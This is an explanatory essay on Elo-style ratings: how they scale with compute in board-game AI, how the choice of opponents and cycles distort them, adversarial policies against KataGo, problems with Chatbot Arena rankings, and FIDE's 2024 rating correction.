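The odds are N_A to N_B, which makes the rating gap 400 × log10(N_A/N_B). Ten times the compute adds 400 points, and twice the compute adds 120. In a reply to Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord describes an even simpler version, in which the players put tickets into a hat and a single draw decides the winner.

The proof doesn't depend on the distribution's shape, because only the order of the numbers matters. The table gives the median of a player's highest number for three distributions: an even spread between 0 and 1, the standard normal curve, and a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding any number x above 1 is 1/x.

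| Draws | Even spread | Normal | Heavy-tailed | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 15 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 2.46 | 145 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20 | 1,443 | 1200 |

The Elo line is the same for the even spread and the heavy-tailed distribution, so it doesn't measure how much the best number improves. With the even spread, a player's best number is already close to the maximum after 1,000 draws, whereas with the heavy-tailed distribution it grows about tenfold with every tenfold increase in draws.

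*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* uses the fact that Elo ratings don't depend on the size of a win. Its programs learn tasks that have no opponent, and their average score may not rise smoothly with compute, even when compute is used optimally. The study therefore simulates two-player games between the programs, fits Elo ratings to the win rates and draws the line through those ratings.

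For some tasks, people actually run this kind of contest with AI. A language model can attempt an open-ended problem many times, and an automatic evaluator can pick the best attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* compares this method with four AI agents that revise their own work. The agents tackled 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) per session. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three separate sessions gave a result 264 points better than a single long session. In this setting a slope above 400 does have a useful meaning, which is that an agent gains more from continuing its work than from starting afresh.

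The same comparison is looser for board games, where no evaluator picks the best of several complete attempts. The match with Hex is also approximate. Neumann and Gros calculate from Jones's data that strength grows roughly as C^1.3, whereas in the contest it grows in proportion to compute. In their own experiments, the exponent was 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago and 0.37 for the board game Oware. These correspond to about 220 and 150 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

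The contest model can fit these slopes if the draws differ in quality. Suppose each of A's draws is as good as the highest of q ordinary draws. Hamilton and colleagues show that the odds formula still holds, with A's strength equal to the number of draws times q. In Hex, doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Doubling the number of draws would account for a factor of 2, and q would have to rise by a factor of about 1.2 to account for the rest. In Connect Four, doubling compute multiplies the odds by only 1.46, as if more than half of the extra draws repeated earlier ones. But with an adjustable q the model can fit any slope, so it no longer explains why a game has the slope it does.

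### The first decisive mistake

In a model closer to a real game, the players take turns until one makes a decisive mistake and loses. On each of their moves, A makes such a mistake with probability e_A and B with probability e_B, independently of earlier moves.

Suppose A moves first. In any pair of moves, A loses with probability e_A, and wins with probability (1 − e_A) × e_B, by moving safely before B errs. If neither errs, they are back where they started. The odds of A winning are therefore

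(1 − e_A) × e_B/e_A ≈ e_B/e_A

The approximation is good when mistakes are rare. If A errs on 1% of moves and B on 2%, the exact odds are 1.98 to 1 and the approximation gives 2 to 1.

Strength in this model is the inverse of the error rate. If the error rate falls as C^(−k), the odds are (C_A/C_B)^k and the slope is 400k. Halving the error rate always adds 120 points, whether it falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. To match the observed slopes, each doubling of compute would have to eliminate nearly 60% of a program's decisive mistakes in Hex and about a third in Connect Four.

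The chance of a mistake can vary during the game. Hamilton and colleagues derive the same odds for competing risks that rise and fall over time, provided their ratio stays constant. For example, a sharp middlegame may be ten times as dangerous as the opening without changing the odds, as long as it is ten times as dangerous for both players.

Players can also recover from mistakes. Hex has no draws, so in every position one side could force a win. A decisive mistake gives the forced win to the opponent, who may later give it back by making one too. If the forced win changes sides often enough, A has it for a share e_B/(e_A + e_B) of the time and wins about that share of games. Hamilton and colleagues derive this formula from a general model of matches in which the lead switches back and forth.

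This version becomes inaccurate near perfect play. Suppose A averages one mistake per game that would give away a winning position, and B averages two. If they alternate starting with the advantage, A should score 0.66, close to the formula's two thirds. If both players then make only a tenth as many mistakes, A scores 0.54. The rating gap falls from 114 points to 30, even though B still errs twice as often as A, because whoever starts with the advantage now usually keeps it. This could flatten a curve of rating against log compute near the top even if error rates kept falling at the same pace.

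The slope also depends on the rules of the game. Hamilton and colleagues also show that if a player loses only after making r more decisive mistakes than the opponent, the odds become approximately (e_B/e_A)^r. The slope then becomes 400kr, so two games could have very different slopes even if compute reduced mistakes equally fast in both.

Human chess doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. ChessBase's *Grandmaster blunders* reports that blunders become exponentially rarer as ratings rise, as the model predicts, but the decline is much too slow. In *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves*, the share of moves that lost at least a pawn's worth of advantage fell from 24.6% for players rated in the 800s to 7.3% for those in the 2800s. The model requires decisive mistakes to become 100,000 times rarer over those 2,000 Elo points, though most of the blunders counted here probably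 don't decide the game by themselves.

### The link to neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws offer a possible reason why errors might fall as a power of compute. These laws describe how a neural network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls approximately as C^(−α) in many settings.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows how a power law in loss can produce a power law in error rate. If L is a language model's loss minus the unavoidable part, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting T of them right in a row is e^(−LT), so the chance of at least one error is about LT when LT is small. Doubling T doubles every model's error rate, so T cancels in the ratio of two models' error rates. If decisive mistakes in a game followed the same rule, a program's rating would rise by 400α points per tenfold increase in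 compute.

Language-model exponents would make this slope very shallow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports values of α around 0.09, which would give about 36 points per tenfold increase in compute and a doubling score of 0.516. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, which implies about 62 points per tenfold increase. The board-game slopes are much steeper, at roughly 150 to 510 points. Either decisive mistakes in these games become rarer much faster than language-model loss falls, or a small difference in error rates affects results more than the simplest model allows.

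Estimates of the exponents depend on how researchers treat the unavoidable part of the loss. Even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fits that ignore this unavoidable loss can easily understate the exponent by a factor of more than two.

The Elo line would flatten if the rate of decisive mistakes had a floor. Suppose 0.01% of moves are mistakes that no amount of compute removes, while the other mistakes start at 1% of moves and fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. The first three increases then add 385, 296 and 104 points. Perfect play exists in chess and Hex, so such a floor would come from the program's design and not from the game.

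Neumann and Gros found no power law in the loss of their Connect Four programs. They generated positions by making random moves, had a perfect solver label them, and compared the labels with the networks' predictions. The loss in predicting the winner fell slightly and then rose slightly as the networks grew. The loss in predicting the best move fell but stayed far from the minimum. Playing strength still rose as a clean power of network size, so neither loss was a good guide to it.

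Random positions may be the wrong ones to study, because some positions occur in play far more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the frequency of a position falls as a power of its frequency rank, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. In one theory of neural scaling, networks learn separate tasks in order of frequency, and larger networks learn more of them. What remains unlearned then shrinks as a power of network size.

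Some of their evidence supports this theory. Programs had lower loss on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common ones were harder for a conventional solver. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the programs chose their moves, the exponents for position frequency and playing strength changed together. But the theory doesn't fully fit their results. Its formula gives a decreasing power law only if the frequency exponent is above 1, and the measured exponents were not. The loss also rose smoothly with rarity, without the sharp step between learned and unlearned tasks that the theory assumes.

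Neumann and Gros's results for Oware show why an average loss can mislead. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. They were better at predicting positions near the end of the game, where a program can often find the right move by search anyway, but worse at predicting openings, where mistakes matter more. Neumann and Gros conclude that there is still no full model connecting the positions a program learns from to its Elo rating.

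### When errors add up

Small errors add up to decide many games. Suppose that the program with the smaller total error in a game wins, and that the average total falls as a power of compute. Whether the ratings form a straight line against log compute then depends on how much the totals vary from game to game.

In the table, each program plays the one with a tenth of its compute, and the average total halves with every tenfold increase in compute. With "fixed noise", the difference between two programs' totals follows a normal curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 4 at every level.

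| Compute | Average total error | Elo gain, fixed noise | Elo gain, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – |
| 10 | 4 | 290 | 290 |
| 100 | 2 | 140 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 70 | 290 |

With fixed noise, the first tenfold increase removes 4 units of error, and the stronger program scores 84%. The third removes only 1 unit, which is small relative to the noise, and the score is 60%. All further increases together would add about another 70 points. The curve flattens even though each tenfold increase still cuts the error by the same proportion.

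If the noise shrinks in proportion to the errors, the line is straight again. Each program's total is then its average m multiplied by a random factor X, which has the same distribution for every program. A wins if m_A × X_A is less than m_B × X_B, which means X_A/X_B is less than m_B/m_A. A's chance of winning therefore depends only on m_B/m_A, which is the same for every tenfold increase in compute.

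Real noise may lie between these cases. If the total is a count of independent mistakes of equal size, its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so the noise shrinks more slowly than the average. Halving the average count from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1 gains about 340, 230 and 160 points, with equal counts treated as draws.

Chess results suggest that the noise may be closer to fixed. If it shrank in proportion to players' errors, a one-pawn advantage would be worth much more between strong players than between weak ones, because strong players would rarely lose it. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a computer science blog post, players' average score is an almost perfect logistic function of a chess engine's evaluation of the position, and the curve is only a little flatter for lower-rated players. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from human players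 and measures advantage in the engine's own units.

How a game ends also affects the noise. If play continues until one side has made a fixed number of mistakes, stronger players last longer, and the odds again depend only on the ratio of the error rates. Suppose the first player to make five mistakes loses. A player who errs half as often as the opponent wins 85.5% of games, so halving the error rate is worth 308 Elo points instead of 120. Hamilton and colleagues trace this family of contests to a 1990 paper by Hal Stern. When a single event decides the game, win probabilities follow the logistic curve, and as the required number of events grows, they approach Thurstone's normal model.

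### Measurements that could tell the models apart

A slope of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute could come from a random-number contest in which the number of useful draws grows as the square root of compute. It could also come from a game decided by a single mistake, with an error rate falling as C^(−0.5), or from a game that a player loses by falling two mistakes behind, with an error rate falling as C^(−0.25). We can't tell from the slope which of these models applies, even though the exponent of the error rate is twice as large in one game as in the other. A bend in the line could likewise come from fixed noise, a floor under the error rate or the approach of perfect play.

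In games that a computer has solved, researchers could use the solver to count every move that turns a won position into a lost one. If the first such mistake settles the game, the winning side should change at most once per game, and the rate of these mistakes should fall as compute grows, with the exponent that the Elo slope implies. This simple model is wrong if the winning side changes repeatedly, or if the slope is several times steeper than the error rates imply.

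Lopsided matches would provide a separate test. The logistic curve holds at any rating gap in the random-number contest, and approximately so in the first-mistake model, but it fails in the race to five mistakes. If one player's error rate is halved three times in that race, the logistic curve fitted to close matches predicts that the weaker player will win about one game in 207, while the true figure in the model is about one in 690. Researchers would need thousands of games to see the difference, but Jones's use of 1,024 games per pair suggests that this is feasible for small games.

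A similar puzzle in research on AI agents is why they succeed less often at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a long task is a chain of steps and that failure at any step ruins it. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Hilton proposed a random-number contest between the agent and the task, in which longer tasks get more draws. Under this model, the same agent would complete a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Hilton judged that the two models explained data from the AI evaluator METR about equally well. If task length measures the number of draws, one fitted coefficient should be 1, and for the AI models it ranged from 0.71 to 1.13.

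Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations.

For games, the equivalent would be to have the same two programs replay the same positions many times. The contest models assume that mistakes occur independently at random in each game, but a program may reliably misplay a few kinds of position. Its win rate would then depend on how often each opponent steers the game into those positions, so a single error rate could not predict its results against every opponent.

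## How the choice of opponents changes a rating

If a program's mistakes depend partly on its opponent, its rating depends on which opponents it has played. Suppose program X scores 75% against Y, and Y scores 75% against Z, but X scores only 60% against Z. A researcher who has X play only Y, and Y play Z, adds two gaps of 191 points and puts X 382 points above Z. Another researcher, who uses only the games between X and Z, puts the gap at 70 points. These estimates differ by 312 points, which is unlikely to be luck, because the standard error of the difference would be about 67 points with 100 games per pair.

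Fitting all the results at once gives a compromise that depends on how often each pair plays. If every pair plays equally often, the fit puts X 172 points above Z. If the neighbours play each other ten times as often as X plays Z, the gap grows to 333 points, even though each pair's win rate is unchanged.

The schedule matters because the fit only has to reproduce each player's total score. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that many different tables of results therefore lead to the same ratings. With an equal schedule, X, Y and Z get the same ratings from their results as they would if X had scored 67.5% against both of the others and Y had scored 67.5% against Z. A rating summarises how a player did on average against a particular pool. It predicts individual matches reliably only if the rating gaps implied by head-to-head results add up along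 every chain of players.

### Four curves for the same programs

In a compute study, the choice of opponents can change both the slope and the shape of the curve. Suppose a program scores 75% against one with a tenth of its compute, 82% against one with a hundredth and 86% against one with a thousandth. The table shows the ratings that four such programs would get from different schedules, with the weakest always set to zero.

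| Compute | Neighbours only | Everyone plays everyone | Only against the weakest | Only against the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 191 | 139 | 191 | 52 |
| 100 | 382 | 272 | 263 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 573 | 410 | 315 | 315 |

The neighbour-only ladder gives a straight line with a slope of 191 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the round robin, in which every program plays every other, gives a nearly straight line with a slope of about 137. The curve flattens when the weakest program is the only opponent, which looks like diminishing returns, and steepens when the strongest is the only opponent, which looks like increasing returns.

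In this example the score depends only on the ratio of compute, so a better link function would turn all four columns into the same straight line. No link function could do that if one program were unusually weak against one opponent. This could easily happen if each program trained against the previous one and learned to exploit patterns in its play. The problem is well known in cases where a program is rated only against its own earlier versions, and it can inflate the apparent gains.

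In Jones's Hex study, by contrast, the single top-rated opponent gave a steeper slope than the round robin.

A single reference opponent also works only over a limited range. A program rated 1,200 points above it loses about one game in a thousand, so a small error in the number of losses changes the rating considerably. A curve that covers a wider range needs intermediate opponents, and its total rise then depends on many separately measured rating gaps between them.

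Sampling error builds up along such a ladder. If neighbours play 1,000 games and the stronger one scores 75%, the standard error of each gap is about 13 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so after 16 steps the gap between top and bottom has a standard error of about 51 points, which is small compared with the ladder's height of over 3,000 points. A consistent bias is worse because it doesn't cancel. If every step overstated the gap by 10 points, the top program would be rated 160 points too high.

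The errors in a ladder are also correlated. A lucky result on the fifth step raises the rating of every program above it, so the ratings can drift away from the true line and bend gradually by chance. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes the errors are independent, so it usually makes the slope look more certain than it is.

Adding matches between programs two steps apart would test the product rule and make the ladder more reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows why such matches help, using 2,000 simulated games among seven invented players whose results followed the Elo formula exactly. The fitted ratings put all seven in the right order when every pair could meet, but misplaced four of them when only some pairs could. Since the formula held by construction, the sparse schedule caused the errors.

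### Cycles and copies

Balduzzi and colleagues give a way to separate what a rating captures from what it leaves out. Their method converts every win rate into the rating gap it would imply on its own, then sets each player's rating to the average of that player's gaps to everyone in the pool, including a gap of zero to themselves. These ratings are usually close to the maximum-likelihood fit when the matches are not too lopsided. The cyclic part of the results is the part that differences between these ratings do not explain.

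For X, Y and Z, the ratings are 87, 0 and −87. The cyclic part adds 104 points to X against Y, to Y against Z, and to Z against X. The ratings put X 174 points above Z, and subtracting 104 leaves the 70 points from their direct games. The results have this large cyclic part even though X beats both of the others, so the three programs don't form a cycle in the ordinary sense.

When results are partly cyclic, adding a copy of a player can change everyone's ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues use an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. All three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent that it nearly always beats and A another that it nearly always loses to. A maximum-likelihood fit then puts B 179 points above A and predicts that B will win 74% of their games, although A wins 99% of them.

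Copies of a player don't distort the ratings if the results are exactly additive, because they only supply more data about the same player. Compute studies often include many saved versions of one program from different points in its training, which may be nearly copies. If the program has a peculiar weakness, including 50 versions instead of five gives that weakness more influence over the other players' ratings.

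Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo to handle cycles. In its simplest form, it gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, u and v. If we measure the ratings in units of log-odds,

log-odds of A beating B = r_A − r_B + u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

The last two terms change sign when A and B swap places, so the predictions for the two players always agree. The terms cancel when the players are identical. Bertrand and colleagues prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* that, apart from a borderline case, a game described by these terms alone is either entirely cyclic or entirely transitive. The extra numbers can therefore describe either a cycle or players like X, Y and Z, who have a clear order but whose rating gaps don't add up.

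Three Go programs beat one another in a cycle. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Ordinary Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three.

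This is only modest evidence for the method. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted it to eight programs, which form just 28 pairs. A model with three numbers per program should fit such a small table better than Elo does, even if the extra numbers mostly describe noise.

Multidimensional Elo doesn't solve the problem of copies, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out. Balduzzi and colleagues address it separately with Nash averaging. The method is based on a game in which two people each choose a mixture of programs from the pool and try to get the better odds against the other's mixture. There is always a mixture that no other can beat on average, and a program's Nash average is its average log-odds against that mixture. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Copies then split a single share of the mixture, so in the example with two copies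 of C, all the players tie.

Under Nash averaging, if one program beats all the others, the unbeatable mixture contains only that program, and every program's rating depends on its results against that one. This produces the steepening compute curve in the last column of the table above. The weakest programs' ratings would also have to come from games they almost never win, and adding a stronger program would change the reference opponent for every program.

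*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents another method that copies can't distort. It also works outside the two-player games with strictly opposed interests that Nash averaging requires. Protection from copies is useful in a compute study, but it doesn't make equal rating gaps mean the same thing at every level.

### Where cycles are most common

These problems may affect some parts of a compute curve more than others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy have few cycles among the worst and best players and many in between. Mid-level players can have different styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. At the top, there are fewer ways to play well, so overall skill matters more than style.

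They tested this on games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. For each game, they made about 1,000 programs by varying the amount of search and the random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They found the unbeatable mixture, set aside the programs in it, and repeated the process with the rest. The resulting groups were largest at intermediate strength, as the hypothesis predicts. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

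Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof uses strategies that signal their identities through their moves in the first part of the game, and then win or lose on purpose. The rules allow such a cycle, but no sensible player would play this way.

If the hypothesis is right, the choice of opponents should change the ranking least near the top of a compute curve. The slope there could still be wrong, because a clear order doesn't guarantee that rating gaps are additive. The tests also used ordinary search programs, none of them trained to exploit a specific opponent.

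### Weak programs that beat KataGo

An opponent trained to exploit one program can create a cycle even at the highest level of play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries by having them repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their main adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

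The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans, and it needed only about 14% as much training compute as KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat it, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues note that this conflicts with the expectation that highly skilled play is mostly free of cycles. But the adversary isn't highly skilled, and the players in this cycle differ greatly in general strength.

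A single rating can't describe these results. The 97.3% score alone would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Now suppose KataGo scores 76% against each of nine equally strong ordinary programs, which puts it 200 points above them. If an adversary then joins that beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses every game to the other nine, KataGo's lead over the ordinary programs falls to 114 points in a full round robin. The adversary is rated 379 points below the ordinary programs, although it is the only player with a winning record against KataGo.

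More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but slowly. As KataGo's search increased from 4,096 to 10 million steps per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%. KataGo gained about 135 Elo points per tenfold increase in search, although the result at 10 million steps comes from only 50 games. A rating curve based only on this opponent would rise steadily, but KataGo would still be rated below the adversary, which amateurs can beat.

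KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. After that, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a later version, even with little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tried nine rounds in which the adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other, and built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three.

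| Program under attack | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the version from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but the protection did not extend to new variants, most of which used the same kind of ring.

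Adversaries like these probably have little effect on the published lines, because few compute studies include them. A rising line shows that programs do better against opponents resembling those in the pool, but the programs may still have as many exploitable weaknesses as before.

### When the games are votes

Language-model leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports scores in Elo units. The scores depend on the prompts and voters as well as the opposing models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against relying on a single ranking for all uses, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that combined scores hide differences in performance between tasks.

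*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Luce's choice axiom, which implies the rule for multiplying odds, fails for similar models in Chatbot Arena. This problem with near-copies matters in practice because companies often release several closely related models.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how a dishonest voter could exploit a rating's dependence on the pool of opponents. A Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by their total points. A voter who wants model A to overtake model B can therefore vote against B whenever B meets a third model. This lowers B's rating and improves A's rank without any extra votes on A.

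Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena votes on 243 models and found other ways in which the process favoured some companies. One was private testing, which let companies test several versions of a model before release and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores overstates a model's skill on average, just as a student's best exam result overstates their usual performance.

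The size of this effect is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions; in another, they report about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose that amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

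The two sides are partly measuring different things. After 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of roughly 6 points. If a company tested 50 identical versions, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 or 100 points is possible only if the versions really differ in how much voters like them. New votes won't remove the part of the gain that comes from those differences, and LMArena counts that part as a real improvement.

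Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, an ordinary chance difference given that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, which is a bigger gap than chance would usually produce, but it is a single comparison.

Researchers make a similar selection when they draw a line through the best rating at each level of compute. If they try 50 training runs at one level and five at another, luck will inflate the best rating more at the level with 50. The bias should be small when each program plays thousands of games, as in Jones's Hex study, but it could matter when games take too much compute to play many of them.

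Even a real gain in Arena score may not carry over to other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with increasing amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training data, a gain of about 204 Elo points. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the score on the Arena itself would rise. The experiment still illustrates how a rating can improve by 200 points against one opponent on one set of prompts without a general improvement.

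Newer rating methods address some of these problems. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), am-ELO estimates each voter's reliability along with the ratings. Another system, Multi-Elo, is a response to evidence that a single score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual accuracy. These methods can make scores more informative, but they still compare models only on the prompts and against the opponents that the Arena provides.

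The Arena's pool also changes as models leave it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the Arena listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the consequences with four models whose strengths differed across two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons used one task, and the mix then shifted towards the other. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking of the four changed, because the departed model's results came mostly from the earlier task while the others had results from both.

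## How ratings drift over time

A chess federation's pool changes every month as new players join, juniors improve and older players stop competing, so the level of play that a given rating represents can change. Ratings have inflated if a player rated 1800 today is weaker than one rated 1800 ten years ago, and deflated if today's player is stronger. Rising ratings alone don't prove inflation, since players may have improved.

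### How points enter, move and leave

When two players have the same K-factor, the winner gains the same number of points that the loser loses. The total number of points in the pool therefore changes only when players join or leave, when opponents have different K-factors, or when a special rule adds or removes points.

Newcomers who start with ratings that are too low pull down everyone else's. Suppose 100 players are all correctly rated 1500, and an equally good newcomer starts at 1200. The newcomer's expected score under the formula is 15%, but the actual score is about 50%, so the newcomer's rating climbs by nearly 300 points. Those points come from the other players, who each end up about 3 points lower although they play as well as before. With 30 such newcomers, everyone would end up at about 1431. Newcomers who start too high have the opposite effect.

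A junior who starts with an accurate rating and then improves also takes points from opponents, but the higher K-factor for juniors limits this. When a junior with a K-factor of 40 plays an adult with a K-factor of 20, the junior's rating changes by twice as much as the adult's. A junior whose rating rises by 300 points therefore takes only 150 from adults, and the system creates the other 150. If the junior's rating is already accurate, the points created by wins and destroyed by losses cancel on average.

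This remedy fails when juniors mostly play each other. If both players have a K-factor of 40, their games add no points to the pool, even if both are improving. Sonas considers this the biggest weakness of the current rules and notes that Chess Scotland handles it by giving points to both players when two equally rated juniors draw.

A player's retirement doesn't change anyone else's rating, but it can stop others from winning back points they lost to that player. A player who climbs from 1200 to 1800 has taken up to 600 points from others. Opponents win those points back if the player keeps competing while their skill declines, but not if the player retires at 1800. When most players leave with more points than they started with, the ratings of those who remain tend to deflate.

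If ratings cannot fall below a floor, the floor can add points to the pool, because a player already there loses nothing in a defeat while the winner still gains. A floor can also be an entry requirement that keeps weaker players off the list. According to the blogger vladchess in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025), FIDE's first list had a floor of 2200 and only about 600 players. By the end of 2012 the floor had dropped to 1000, which let in many more beginners and children.

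The ratings of groups that rarely play each other can drift apart. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, points out that a player who breaks even against opponents all underrated by 400 points will stay underrated by 400 points too. It puts many of the differences between countries at 50 to 100 points.

### FIDE's correction of 2024

The low initial ratings that Sonas blamed for stretching the scale below 2000 did little harm at first. Between 2010 and 2013, 46% of new ratings were from 1600 to 1899. Players who started near the bottom tended to gain points at once, and those who started above 2000 tended to lose them, so the errors roughly cancelled. From 2015, the most common initial ratings were between 1000 and 1199. Players who received them gained the most points in their first 15 games, and too few overrated newcomers joined to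 balance them.

The losses spread upwards slowly because players mostly meet others of similar strength. Ratings therefore fell further in the lower part of the list than at the top, which widened the gaps between them. In a document on FIDE's website, Sonas wrote that deflation had almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players.

He also compared games in which a player rated between 2400 and 2799 was at least 412 points above the opponent. These favourites scored over 95% in 2010–11, 94.2% in 2016–17 and 92.1% in 2022–23. Leads of this size gave a smaller advantage over time, as they would if the weaker players had become underrated.

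The correction took effect on 1 March 2024 and raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 by two fifths of its distance from 2000. This reduced every gap between ratings in that range to 60% of its former size without changing the order of the players. About 350,000 players gained points, while nearly 70,000 above 2000 kept their old ratings, according to the Chess.com article *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*.

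FIDE also tried to stop the ratings from stretching again. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists a new floor of 1400 and a new calculation of first ratings, which adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against players rated 1500, a performance of about 1260. Adding the two draws makes it two points from seven games against an average rating of 1586. That raises the performance to about 1430, which is enough to get onto the list.

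Sonas tested the correction by applying it to the January 2022 ratings and recalculating them from the games played over the next two years. The correction removed about two thirds of the gap between favourites' expected and actual scores. Most of the remaining gap was due to ratings above 2000, which the correction had not changed.

*Should These Quantities Be Linear?* argues against basing a permanent correction on results from 2021 to 2023. Many young players had improved during the pandemic without playing official games, so their ratings were years out of date. The post estimates that one Indian teenager rated 1845 was playing at about 2400, so each master she played would lose about 5 points on average. Ratings like hers would eventually catch up without any change to the formula. But the pandemic can't explain the whole problem, because the same compression would also have removed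 almost all the discrepancies in games from 2017 to 2019.

The size of the correction is also open to dispute. According to the post, a correction of anywhere from 200 to 400 points at the bottom of the list is plausible, though its own measure of move quality also shows a break near 2000. The post criticises the plan for leaving out deflation above that level.

Another dispute concerned the 400-point rule, which treats rating gaps above 400 points as exactly 400. In 2022 FIDE limited the rule to one game per tournament, so favourites had to score more than 92% in their other lopsided games to avoid losing points. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, estimated that about 24,000 players had lost points through this change and proposed restoring those points. FIDE lifted the limit in 2024 but scrapped the rule for players rated 2650 or more in 2025, according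 to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025).

It is unclear whether the correction stopped the deflation. vladchess reports that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and takes this as evidence that deflation continued. But the list gained about 3,500 players a month. In a pool of 420,000, that many newcomers would lower the average by a point a month if their first ratings were 120 points below it, even if no established player lost rating points. The ratings of players whose skill is stable would be better evidence. In vladchess's own data for 2024, players at ages when skill should be stable gained slightly when they played more. This doesn't look like rapid deflation, though the most active players may have been improving.

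### A kink without any change in play

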